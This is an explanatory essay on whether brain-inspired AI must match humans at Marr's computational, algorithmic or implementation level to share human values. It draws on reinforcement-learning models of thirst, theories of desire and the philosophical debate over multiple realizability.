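# At which level of description would brain-inspired AI need to match humans to share their values?

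## What are levels of description, and what would it mean to share human values?

Brain-inspired AI is artificial intelligence that deliberately copies some feature of the brain. The copying can be slight, as when engineers borrowed the staged processing of the visual system for image-recognition networks, or it can go down to individual cells. Most such work aims at better performance, but some researchers hope that a machine resembling a human brain in the right respects will care about roughly what humans care about.

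Proponents of brain-inspired AI disagree about which aspects of the brain to copy. An engineer might copy the problems that a brain solves, the procedures it uses to solve them, or its physical machinery. Copying only the problems could leave out whatever makes people considerate. Copying the machinery could take a very long time and would also reproduce human vices. Comparing these approaches requires terms for the levels of description and a definition of "sharing values" precise enough that a proposal could fail to meet it.

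### Marr's three levels

The usual vocabulary for levels of description comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In 1982, he argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it in three ways, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The **computational level** describes what the device does and why. The register adds 3 and 4 to get 7, and it uses addition because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should make no difference, two piles should cost the same whether the shopper pays for them together or separately, and a refund should cancel a purchase. Marr argued that only addition meets these expectations. Multiplication would violate them, since one free item would reduce the whole bill to zero.

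The **algorithmic level** covers the representation and the procedure. The register might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry. It could also use binary numerals, with their own carrying rule, or Roman numerals, though these would make addition awkward. The **implementation level** covers the physical parts. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register's transistors, so the two match in algorithm but differ in hardware. The philosophical thesis of multiple realizability applies this idea to minds, holding that different kinds of physical state could produce the same kind of mental state.

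The framework need not have exactly three levels. Six years earlier, Marr (1976) had listed four in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, including one for mechanisms between the algorithms and the hardware.

### A glass of water

Cash registers don't want anything, so the next example involves a motive. A woman at her desk gets thirsty, walks to the kitchen and fills a glass.

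Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer an exact statement of the problem she is solving. They treat the state of the body as a point $H$ in a space with one axis for each quantity that the body regulates, such as temperature, glucose or the concentration of the blood. Somewhere in that space lies an ideal point, and the drive $D(H)$ measures how far the body is from it. If an outcome shifts the body by an amount $K$, its reward is the reduction in drive:

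$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

How rewarding water is depends on the drinker's state. To use invented numbers on a single axis, if the ideal is 100 and she is at 90, her drive is 10. A glass worth 6 takes her to 96, so her drive falls to 4 and the reward is 6. A jug worth 25 would instead take her past the ideal to 115, so her drive would rise to 15 and the reward would be −5.

That is a computational description, and it leaves open how she gets to the kitchen. She may plan, picturing the route and predicting what each step will bring, or she may go by habit, because the kitchen has already acquired a high predicted reward. On an ordinary day, she fills the glass either way. But if she has just heard that the kitchen tap is broken, she will go elsewhere if she is planning and still walk to the tap if she is acting from habit.

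Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ*, describe two small brain structures that detect a rise in the body's salt concentration and pass the signal to the cortex, which evokes thirst. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reports that mice begin to drink immediately when experimenters use light to stimulate certain cells in one of these structures, the subfornical organ. Learning involves other cells, which release the chemical dopamine. The experiments in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* separated the taste of a drink from its later effect on the body and showed that rehydration alone was enough to drive learning, as long as the midbrain's dopamine neurons were working.

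A robot that topped up its own coolant could solve the same problem as this woman without resembling her in any other way. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a machine can be human-like at any one of Marr's levels without being so at the others.

### Two readings of the computational level

Writers use "computational level" for two different things, and arguments about copying the brain go wrong when they slide from one to the other.

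Some researchers take the computational level to mean the input-output function, that is, which response follows which situation. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, defines it this way, though he adds that many researchers have since used it to mean the *best* input-output function under some set of assumptions. Ying and colleagues also equate the level with behaviour. Others take it to mean the objective. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply the levels to DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, and give its computational-level goal as maximising a numerical reward. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, look to the training objective, which for a language model is chiefly to predict the next piece of text.

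Marr's "what and why" covers more than behaviour. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, complain that most commentators kept the "what" and dropped the "why". Their example is a brainstem network that converts signals for eye velocity into signals for eye position. The network computes integration, in the sense of calculus, because an eye's position is the integral of its velocity, and computing anything else would send the eyes to the wrong place. This "why" concerns the fit between a function and its surroundings. Like the cash register, the brainstem network pursues no goals, so the objective reading applies most naturally to systems that learn or act towards ends.

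Two systems can respond to situations in the same way but have different objectives, or the reverse. Two carers might each bring a patient water every hour, one wanting the patient to be well and the other wanting a good report from the inspector. As long as the inspector visits daily, they respond to every situation in the same way, despite their different objectives. Two chess players can both be trying to win and still choose different moves from the same position.

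GPT-4, a language model from 2023, was trained to predict text, but its users also asked it to count. Ku and colleagues recount tests in which it counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. A user who tried only round numbers would have missed the difference between counting and what the model was trained to do.

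Two objectives can sometimes produce exactly the same behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises its total reward also minimises its total deviation from the bodily ideal, so long as it discounts the future, meaning that it counts later rewards for less than earlier ones. Without discounting, the equivalence fails. Each reward is a drop in drive, so an undiscounted sum of rewards equals the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A day of severe dehydration followed by one long drink then scores as well as a day of steady comfort. Whether "seek reward" and "stay healthy" lead to the same behaviour therefore depends on whether the agent discounts the future, which a few hours of observation might never reveal.

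### Do the levels come apart in a brain?

On an ordinary computer, the program is separate from the chip, and the same program can run on many chips. A neural network, artificial or biological, has no separately written program. What it has learned is stored in the strengths of the connections between its units, so changing the connections changes the procedure. As Ku and colleagues remark, neural networks therefore blur the line between algorithm and implementation. The same type of network can also be classified at either level. Hamrick and Mohamed place DQN's image-processing network under implementation when they describe the whole agent, but they place the same type of network under algorithm when they describe a vision system on its own. They regard this as zooming in and out, and consider it a strength of the scheme.

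Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, takes such cases as a sign that the levels don't distinguish anything. A recurrent network, he says, could plausibly belong to any of the three. He also objects to Marr's advice to start from the problem and come to the neurons later. That approach worked for easy problems such as locating a sound with two ears, where a theorist proposed a circuit of delay lines in 1948, long before anyone had evidence for one. It failed for object recognition, where Marr's own proposals led to dead ends, nor did it lead anyone to predict discoveries such as grid cells, neurons involved in navigation that researchers found through recording. Pillow also doubts that the levels are separate in living tissue, and quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon's remark that Marr was simply wrong if the connection *is* the computation.

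Máté Lengyel argued the opposite in a companion piece, *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*. Bechtel and Shagrir defend the levels by pointing to patterns of organisation that give the same result in different materials. For instance, two components that inhibit each other can form a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and stays on until the input has dropped much lower. Biologists found this pattern in networks of genes that regulate one another, and modelling showed that it works under a broad range of conditions. A list of the parts would not reveal the pattern. Hamrick and Mohamed add a practical argument. The objection that DQN does not really know what a paddle is could mean that its objective did not require learning about objects, or that its network is badly suited to representing them, and these two problems have different remedies.

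Much of Pillow's case concerns where neuroscientists should begin, but we don't need to settle that to ask what a copy of the brain has preserved. His doubt that the brain's algorithm can be separated from its neurons is harder to set aside. If it can't be, engineers may not be able to copy the algorithm and leave out the neurons.

### Reward, value and goal

Proposals about values borrow their terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward without instruction. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) starts with Pavlov's dogs, which learned from experience that food followed a signal and came to salivate at the signal.

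A **reward function** is the rule that scores what happens to the agent. In an animal it corresponds to the innate drives, and the drive-reduction formula above is one proposal for it. A **value function** is a learned estimate of how much reward lies ahead. For a situation $s$ it has the form

$$V(s) = \text{expected } \left( r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \right)$$

where $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the coming rewards and $\gamma$, a number below 1, does the discounting. When events turn out better than the estimate, the agent raises it, and when they turn out worse, the agent lowers it. Many neuroscientists think that bursts of dopamine carry this teaching signal, as *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* explains.

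An animal's learned responses can conflict with what its reward function favours. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature faded because the animals learned to warm up when the cue came. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue but no alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had warmed up because the cue predicted alcohol, and without the alcohol this response moved them away from the ideal temperature it had been learned to maintain.

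A **learned goal** is an outcome that the agent has learned to represent and pursue, such as a full glass, a finished thesis or a kept promise. Rewards help shape these goals, but the goals are seldom about reward. A person who is fasting, for example, refuses water even when the drive to drink is strongest. "Human values", in the everyday sense, are mostly goals and standards like these. The estimate $V(s)$ is also called a "value", but only by an accident of terminology.

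### Three senses of sharing values

The weakest sense of sharing human values is **choosing as people do in familiar situations**. A care robot might bring water when its patient asks, knock before entering and leave the patient's letters alone. It would then agree with decent people on the cases its builders trained and tested it on, but a long enough list of instructions could produce the same behavior.

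**Choosing alike in new situations** takes more. Suppose a doctor now limits the patient to a litre and a half of fluid a day because of a weak heart, the patient begs for another glass of water, and the robot's builders never thought of this case. Most people would weigh the pleading against the danger, and perhaps look for another way to relieve a dry mouth. A robot that had learned "bring water when asked" and one that had learned "keep the patient well" would have acted alike until now, but would act differently here.

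The most demanding sense is **forming and revising values in the same way**. Someone who lives through a drought may come to think long showers are selfish, argue with the neighbours about it, and later decide that the neighbours were partly right. To share values in this sense, a machine would have to change its mind after similar experiences and for similar reasons. A machine could agree with someone even in new situations and still not do this. For example, a machine that always chose as a respectable slave-owner of 1750 would have chosen, and never revised its values, would share almost nobody's values today.

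A shared way of forming values also doesn't guarantee shared choices. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) points out that even identical twins can lead very different lives. A machine that formed its values exactly as a child does, but from experiences no child has had, might end up with values no human holds.

The first two senses concern the input-output function, over a narrow range of situations or a wide one. The third concerns how that function changes over a lifetime, so the reward function and the learning procedure seem more important. How much of either a machine would need is an open question.

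All three senses need a qualification, because humans disagree with one another. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine standard AI tests, each with one official answer. On average, people gave that answer 69.7% of the time. They did so 88% of the time for simple ethical questions, 72% for judgements of whether an act was morally permissible, and 45%, which is below chance, for judgements of whether remarks were supportive. Some of this gap reflects poor official answers, but people also disagreed with one another. For example, they rated one remark about an artist, officially labelled "unsupportive", at an average of 69 on a supportiveness scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of nearly 22.

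Matching humans must therefore mean falling within a range. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing a machine with the whole distribution of human answers. This works well for individual questions but is a looser test of a single agent, because a machine could give a strict answer to one question and a lenient answer to the next, stay within the human range throughout, and still hold a combination of views that no person has. The range also includes cruel people, so falling within it doesn't show that a machine has good character.

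### Which proposals copy which level

In their 2024 paper, a roadmap of what neuroscience could do for AI safety, Mineault and colleagues sort the main proposals by Marr's levels.

| Level | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Computational | Infer the brain's loss functions; build better cognitive architectures; recreate an evolutionary curriculum |
| Algorithmic | Use brain data to supervise the training of AI; build digital twins of sensory systems |
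| Algorithmic and implementation | Build embodied digital twins |
| Implementation | Simulate a whole brain in biophysical detail |

A loss function is a score that learning is meant to reduce, so the first proposal is to search for the brain's objectives. Steven Byrnes's programme, which centres on innate human drives, is similar. A cognitive architecture is an overall design for a mind, here one that scales up existing probabilistic models of human thought. An evolutionary curriculum would take an AI through a series of challenges like the one that shaped animals. Digital twins are models trained to reproduce recorded brain activity, and an embodied twin also controls a simulated body. The biophysical route builds a model from measured wiring and cell properties. Its limiting case is whole-brain emulation, which simulates a particular person's brain.

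The top row mixes the two readings of "computational". Loss functions are objectives, whereas a probabilistic model of thought mainly describes which conclusions follow from which evidence. Many of the proposals are not primarily about values. The roadmap lists eight, the eighth being the use of neuroscience methods to inspect AI systems. According to the roadmap, three help specify what an AI should do: inferring loss functions, the evolutionary curriculum and training on brain data. Digital twins of the senses should make perception harder to fool, which is useful but has little to do with values. The embodied twins, the detailed simulations and the cognitive architectures aim to reproduce a human mind, including its values.

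Mineault and colleagues argue for working at every level at once. Biophysical simulation is probably many years away and would waste a lot of computing power. Working on objectives or algorithms alone might miss some detail on which human robustness depends, and nobody can yet say which details those are. This uncertainty is a reason to work at several levels, but it does not show that a successful copy would need all three. The same researchers concede that humans wage war and favour their own, so they recommend copying only the beneficial traits, which they think is easiest at the computational and algorithmic levels. But selecting those traits requires knowing which features produce them, and the researchers argued for working at every level because that knowledge is missing.

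One of the roadmap's authors later restated the case for a wider audience in The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, again calling for an "all-of-the-above approach". The author acknowledged that many of the relevant human abilities, such as balancing competing rewards and simulating other minds in order to cooperate, remain poorly characterised.

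In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) agree with Pillow that the levels depend on one another, but argue that surprisingly few biological facts restrict which algorithm a brain can use. They think two that matter are that neurons cannot fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy. Adding these constraints to an artificial network that learns a suitable task can produce units that respond much as real neurons do. If this held generally, copying the algorithm without every biological detail would be safer than the roadmap suggested. However, Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated", and their evidence comes largely from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, rather than from the circuits that make an animal thirsty or attached to its young.

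## Is wanting something tied to the hardware that does the wanting?

Engineers can copy human wanting without copying neurons only if something other than neurons can want. Most philosophers of mind assume this is possible. They accept multiple realizability, the thesis that the same kind of mental state can occur in different kinds of physical systems. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) concede that decades of objections, including their own, have not shaken this consensus. Defenders of the thesis have relied on examples such as pain and hunger, so the dispute bears directly on whether a machine could want things. The answer also depends on what wanting is, and the main theories of desire place it at different levels of description.

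### What makes a state a desire?

A person who wants tea tends to make some, likes the thought of it, is disappointed to find none left, and keeps thinking about it while trying to work. Philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies make this state a desire and which merely accompany it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Desire*, 2009).

The most common account of desire defines it by the actions it produces. In the simplest version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about, but this implies that a woman with a stutter wants to stutter. Michael Smith and others therefore add belief, so that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Dennis Stampe objects that a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault may serve that way without wanting to double fault.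 Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this problem by defining a desire as a state whose function is to produce action, which rules out the player's belief because its function is not to cause double faults.

This theory belongs mainly to the computational level, in the sense of the input-output function, because it concerns what an agent would do in different circumstances. It still requires something inside the agent, since an agent with beliefs must represent the world somehow. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett drop that requirement. For them, a creature has desires if crediting it with desires makes good sense of its behaviour as a whole, whatever is going on inside. Functionalists such as David Lewis rely on much the same signs of desire but insist on an inner state that causes them. They therefore place desire at the algorithmic level, though they describe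 the inner state only loosely.

Timothy Schroeder took a different approach in his 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire*. The three faces are action, pleasure and reward-based learning, which *Desire* (Schroeder, 2006) sets out as rival accounts. Schroeder looked for the brain structure that causes all the symptoms of desire and settled on the system that releases dopamine, which he concluded drives learning. On his theory, to want something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. The woman wants tea because her brain treats having tea as a reward and strengthens whatever led to it.

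This theory of desire is algorithmic. Its definition of desire doesn't mention dopamine, so a chip that ran the same kind of learning could have desires. It ties desire more closely to the reward function than to the learned goals that make up most of what people call their values. Oddly, it also implies that a creature unable to move or feel could still want sunny days. Its defenders therefore have to treat desire as something for science to identify, as chemists identified water, and accept that the familiar signs of desire may not be essential to it.

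Other philosophers explain desire in terms of pleasure. Galen Strawson argues that we can conceive of beings that feel pleasure and displeasure but cannot act, and that they would still want the things that pleased them. Carolyn Morillo identifies desire with pleasure, and pleasure with the release of dopamine. If she is right, wanting belongs to the implementation level and a machine without dopamine wants nothing. But rats deprived of their dopamine reward systems can still enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting through that system, which is evidence against her view. A pleasure-based theory also doesn't have to involve a bodily feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure, Fred Feldman treats pleasure as an attitude towards something, an attitude that doesn't essentially involve feeling.

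### A robot that never learns

Suppose the robot that tops up its own coolant follows only rules that its engineers wrote by hand, and nothing that happens to it changes those rules. It measures its temperature, checks a map of the building and drives to the nearest tap. If the door is locked, it works out a route to the next one.

An action theorist will say this robot wants coolant, provided its map counts as a set of beliefs. An interpretationist will agree, because crediting the robot with that desire lets us predict what it will do when the door is locked. A functionalist may hesitate, since the robot has only some of the symptoms of wanting. Schroeder has to deny that it wants anything, and so does Strawson unless the robot feels something.

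Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* calls the mistake of ascribing mental states to things that don't have them "liberalism". Functionalists make this complaint about behaviourists, who define mental states by behaviour alone, and Schroeder could make it about anyone who credits the robot with desires. But his own theory may be too strict. A patient who had lost all capacity to learn from reward might still cross the room for water, enjoy drinking it and complain when a nurse took it away. Most people would say that she wants the water. Schroeder could reply that such a patient may be impossible, because in a real brain one system lies behind all these effects. But that reply is about brains, and engineers can build machines that have some of these effects without the others.

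Many AI systems fall between the robot and the woman with her tea. Developers may train a language model with rewards and then freeze its connections before anyone uses it, so reward has shaped what the model does but it no longer learns from reward. On a learning-based theory, whether the model wants anything depends on whether past learning is enough. Schroeder's definition concerns what an organism uses its representations to do, so it seems to require learning in the present.

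Someone who has to rely on the robot will care less about these verdicts than about the differences behind them. A robot that cannot learn from reward will keep driving to a tap that ran dry last week, whereas an animal would stop. People may also hope for more from a machine than wanting. On Agnieszka Jaworska's account, caring about someone includes being motivated to act for that person's welfare for its own sake, feeling good or bad at their prospects, attending to how they are doing, and having the emotions that fit, such as fear when they are in danger and relief when it passes. Engineers could build a care robot with only the first of these. The more of them we require, the more of a human mind's organisation the robot would have to share.

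### The octopus and the bank note

In the 1950s, some philosophers proposed that mental states are brain states, in the way that water is H₂O. Hilary Putnam's 1967 reply, *The Nature of Mental States*, is still the usual starting point for the view that minds could run on other hardware. Putnam points out that a defender of the brain-state theory must find a physical-chemical state that an organism is in if and only if it is in pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be capable of being in that state, and no creature that cannot feel pain can be capable of it. The laws of nature must guarantee this match, so it must also hold for any extraterrestrial creature that can feel pain.

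Putnam admitted that evolution might arrive at the same physical state for pain everywhere, just as octopuses and mammals evolved very similar eyes from different kinds of cells. But the theory identifies every mental state with one physical state, so a single exception would refute it. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some state, such as hunger, occurs in both mammals and octopuses but has a different physical basis in each.

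The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. At least some mental kinds can be realized by distinct physical kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, that mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise rests on the logic of identity. If hunger were identical to a certain state of human brains, nothing could be hungry without being in that state. Most of the debate has been about the first premise, which has a strong form, that different physical kinds *do* realize some mental state in existing creatures, and a weaker form, that they *could*. The weaker form is the relevant one for AI, but most of the evidence for it comes from arguments for the strong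 form.

Putnam also had a theory of what hungry animals have in common. He described an organism by a table which gives, for each inner state and each sensory input, the probability of every next state and every action:

$$P(\text{next state, action} \mid \text{present state, input})$$

In an invented entry, an animal in state $A$ that senses water has a 90% chance of drinking and passing into state $B$. The table does not specify what $A$ and $B$ are made of. State $A$ is thirst because of its place in the table, so anything with the right table could be thirsty. Putnam adds that the table for a creature that can feel pain must include something like a preference ordering and something like a capacity to learn from experience. The rule-bound robot would lack the capacity to learn.

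His argument that different species share such a table starts from how we use the word "thirsty". He says we would not call an animal thirsty unless its behaviour seemed directed towards drinking and ended once it had drunk. He concludes that every animal we call thirsty has roughly the same organisation, "within wide and ill-defined limits". The limits are wide because people use the word loosely, and much of the later criticism concerns this loose usage.

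Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from hunger to every science above physics. Suppose that psychology contains a law that one kind of state, $S_1$, leads to another, $S_2$: thirst leads to looking for water, say. To reduce this law to physics, a scientist would need physical kinds $P_1$ and $P_2$ such that

$$S_1 \leftrightarrow P_1, \qquad S_2 \leftrightarrow P_2, \qquad P_1 \rightarrow P_2$$

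where the double arrows are themselves laws of nature. Fodor doubts that such laws exist, and his best example comes from economics. Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, applies to monetary exchanges. People have made these with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physicist who listed them all would find nothing interesting that they share. What they have in common is their part in an economy.

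Fodor thinks it increasingly likely that automata could fit psychological descriptions without fitting any neurological ones. Following Putnam, he adds that if one such automaton is possible, then vast numbers are, because equivalent machines "can be made out of practically anything". The only evidence he offers is the analogy with computers, and he says his reasons are not meant to be decisive because the question is empirical.

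### One kind of wanting or several?

Suppose Putnam is right about the facts, and physical state $A$ makes humans hungry while physical state $B$ makes octopuses hungry. Jaegwon Kim argued in 1992 that hunger still could not be a single scientific kind with two different physical bases. Sciences sort things by their causal powers, and a particular case of hunger has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. If $A$ and $B$ have the same powers, they belong to one kind after all, and hunger is not multiply realized. If their powers differ, human hunger and octopus hunger are two kinds that share a name.

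Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, similarly concludes that if psychology's terms name multiply realized functions, then human, ape, Martian and robot psychology must be different sciences. Colin Klein uses brittle materials to make the point. Steel and glass can both be brittle, but most of what materials scientists discover about brittle steel does not apply to brittle glass.

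This may be the most troubling objection in the debate for anyone who hopes to give a machine human values, because it would apply even if the machine could correctly be said to want things. Suppose psychologists established that people who have kept their promises for twenty years seldom begin to break them when nobody is watching. That would be evidence about a machine that had kept its promises so far only if the machine's commitment is the same kind of thing as a person's. If the two are related as brittle steel is to brittle glass, everything we have learned about the reliability of human character could fail to apply to the machine.

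Kim's conclusion is too sweeping, though. Temperature has a different physical basis in a gas, a solid and a plasma, yet heat flows from the hotter body to the colder in all of them. Zenon Pylyshyn gives an example from psychology. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, takes out a phone and presses 9 and then 1. The next key will almost certainly be another 1. We can predict this from what the pedestrian knows and intends, without knowing which neurons are active. A robot that recognised the accident, knew the emergency number and was trying to get help would press the same key.

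So some generalisations hold across different kinds of hardware. Pylyshyn's does because it follows from the goal's content and the agent's knowledge. Generalisations about how a goal holds up over time, such as whether it weakens with fatigue, gives way under temptation or survives a change of circumstances, depend much more on the mechanism. We would need these to judge whether to trust a machine in untried conditions.

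Kim allowed for local reductions, in which a mental kind is identical to one physical kind in humans and to another in octopuses. David Lewis had compared this to a lottery, where the one winning number can be 03 one week and 61 another. But these reductions may have to apply to groups narrower than a species. Human brains reorganise after injury and differ with experience, so critics such as Ned Block feared that psychologists would end up with kinds too narrow to support any general findings.

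### The problem of grain

Putnam compared hunger with "physical-chemical" states of the brain. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, object that no working neuroscientist sorts brains by such states. Neuroscientists talk about activity in a brain area, and they identify the same area in different animals. When Brodmann mapped the cortex in the early twentieth century, he studied 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave corresponding areas the same numbers. Researchers studying human vision still work mainly on macaques. Those who scan human brains average their results across people, and if each person's brain performed the task differently, the averages should show no common pattern.

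Bechtel and Mundale think multiple realizability looked obvious because philosophers used two standards. They described minds coarsely, so that a human and an octopus could both be "hungry", and brains finely, so that any difference in tissue counted. The mismatch goes away when the same standard is used for both. At a coarse grain, the two animals share a mental state and relevant features of their brains. At a fine grain, their brains differ, but so does their hunger, because they seek different foods in different ways and under different conditions. Bechtel and Mundale add that asking whether two states are "the same" makes little sense until someone specifies the purpose of the comparison.

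Aizawa (2009), in *Neuroscience and multiple realization*, disputes the argument from brain mapping. Scientists can use psychological functions to help identify brain areas, and can compare the brains of different species, even if some of those functions are multiply realized. Their success therefore does not rule out multiple realization. Bechtel and Mundale's examples also favoured their case because, as Lawrence Shapiro pointed out, they compared structures that different mammals had inherited from common ancestors. A fair search would look for different brains that produce similar abilities.

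Aizawa has a separate answer to the objection about grain, which he calls realization by compensatory differences. When several factors jointly produce a property, a change in one can cancel a change in another. A 20-kilogram child sitting two metres from the middle of a seesaw exerts the same turning force as a 40-kilogram child sitting one metre away, however finely anyone measures it. If brains work like this in places, a fine description of the function need not match a fine description of the parts one to one. The seesaw shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens with something as complicated as hunger.

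Carrie Figdor argues that cognitive neuroscientists already have a concept, "degeneracy", for structurally different elements performing the same function. Brain scans sometimes show different areas active during the same task, either in different people or in one person on different occasions. But Figdor acknowledges that philosophers have argued for multiple realization in existing creatures mainly from intuition and analogy.

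### Doing the same thing differently

Aizawa's reply leaves open which differences should count. Shapiro argued in 2000 that differences count only if they affect how a thing does its job. A red corkscrew and a blue one are therefore not two ways of being a corkscrew. Neither are a steel one and an aluminium one, because both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork and their other properties are irrelevant to the task. This led Shapiro to a dilemma close to Kim's. Two mechanisms that share the relevant properties are one realization, but if they share few of them, very little will be true of both except what he calls "numbingly dull" laws, such as the law that mousetraps catch mice.

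Shapiro and Thomas Polger later developed this into a test, published in full in their 2016 book. Two things are multiple realizations of a kind if one science groups them together, another separates them, and the features that separate them in the second science are among those that let them do the job for which the first groups them. The differences must also go beyond the ordinary variation that the first science already recognises among members of the kind. Polger and Shapiro call this being "differently the same". A human's camera eye and a fly's compound eye pass the test because they form images in different ways.

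Many celebrated examples fail to show that different kinds of tissue can perform the same function. In one experiment, surgeons rerouted the visual nerves of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the animals could still see. But they saw considerably worse than normal ferrets, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. Their vision remained different to the extent that the tissue did. Mazviita Chirimuuta replies that a test that excludes such cases may miss something important about living things, which often maintain a function while the parts underlying it change.

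Polger and Shapiro also refuse to infer a shared psychological function from shared behaviour. If an AI chooses as people do, we therefore need to investigate further before counting it as an example of human wanting on a chip.

In their 2023 paper, Polger and Shapiro argue that the idea that a program can run on different computers is an important source of the consensus, though perhaps not the only one, and that it involves a confusion between two senses of "abstract". A program, considered as mathematics, is an abstract object that any number of machines might correspond to. A neuroscientist who calls the brain a computer is usually describing a physical process and leaving out some detail. Leaving out detail doesn't make the process realizable in other materials. Physicists ignore a great deal when they describe a ball rolling down a slope, and nobody concludes that the rolling is multiply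 realizable. Turning one sort of input into another isn't enough to make something a computer either, since stomachs do that when they digest food.

Gualtiero Piccinini calls a process medium-independent if even its inputs and outputs can take any physical form, as in adding numbers. Catching mice is not medium-independent because, although many different traps can do it, all of them must deal with actual mice. Hunger looks more like catching mice, because it starts from a shortage in the body and ends with food. Wanting a friend to recover looks more like addition, since news of the friend can arrive by sight, by speech or in a letter, and help can also take many forms. If that is right, the human desires that matter most for AI may be easier to move to other hardware than the bodily drives on which philosophers have concentrated, provided that those desires do not themselves depend on the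 bodily drives.

### Does a full description leave room for other hardware?

Functionalists say a state counts as hunger because of what it does, and they usually conclude that many different materials could support it. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, accepts the premise but uses it to challenge the conclusion, arguing that the more completely we specify what a brain state does, the fewer materials can do it.

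Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with chips, each programmed to turn the same inputs into the same outputs. He expected the person to carry on speaking as before. Cao objects that such a chip would have to reproduce more than a neuron's electrical pulses. A neuron also alters itself, and these changes count as outputs because they affect how it responds later. It responds to gases such as nitric oxide that spread through the surrounding tissue, and to neighbouring cells that are not neurons. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also acts as a signal between them. Evolution never separated the brain's housekeeping from its information processing. A replacement part would have to take part in all these processes at the right speed, and perhaps only something very like a neuron could.

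Simulating the chemistry on a computer doesn't obviously help. A computer can in theory compute anything computable, but there may not be enough time and space to run the simulation in practice. Cao notes that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes enormous computing resources.

How much this matters for values depends on how much of a mind the machine has to match. Cao's doubts concern all the states that make up an ordinary mental life. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about matching very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's properties will matter. Bringing a patient water on request is one such capacity, but forming and revising values over a lifetime is about as far from one as a task can be. Timescale also matters. Cao says a copy that had to match a brain for only a few hundred milliseconds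 could perhaps ignore how brain cells remodel themselves, but those processes are central to learning and memory.

Cao's argument shows that little else could do *everything* a brain does, but not that wanting involves everything a brain does. Two people who both want peace differ in countless details of their chemistry, and each person's chemistry changes during the day. If these differences don't stop them from sharing a value, the description that matters must be coarser than the one Cao relies on. But people vary within a common design. They can share values despite differences in how sensitive their neurons are, but we can't infer what would happen to those values in something with no neurons.

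### Hunger in an octopus, a human and a robot

The hunger example is easier to judge if we add a robot that runs on a battery and recharges itself, and then compare the two levels of description.

| | Human | Octopus | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, coarse grain | Seeks energy when reserves are low | Seeks energy when reserves are low | Seeks energy when reserves are low |
| Hardware, coarse grain | Neurons | Neurons | Chips |
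| Behaviour, fine grain | Wants particular dishes, often at set times and in company | Hunts crabs and other prey, usually alone | Drives to a charging point when the battery falls to 20% |
| Hardware, fine grain | Cortex, hypothalamus, hormones from the gut | No cortex; most neurons are in the arms | Voltage sensor, processor, motors |

Putnam's argument pairs the first row with the last. Bechtel and Mundale would pair the first with the second, or the third with the fourth. The octopus then stops being an example of multiple realization, because it resembles the human in both behaviour and neurons at the coarse grain and in neither at the fine grain. The robot differs from the human even at the coarse grain, where it shares the behaviour but lacks the neurons. Someone could say that all three contain a "control circuit", but that phrase describes a job, not a material. Bechtel and Mundale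 also limited their claim to organic life. Their criticism is strong against the octopus, Putnam's main example, but barely affects the robot example.

The robot probably passes Polger and Shapiro's test as well, since a battery with a voltage sensor and a body with fat and hormones are different ways of keeping something supplied with energy. But grouping the robot with the animals shows only that it seeks energy when it runs low, a result as dull as Shapiro predicted.

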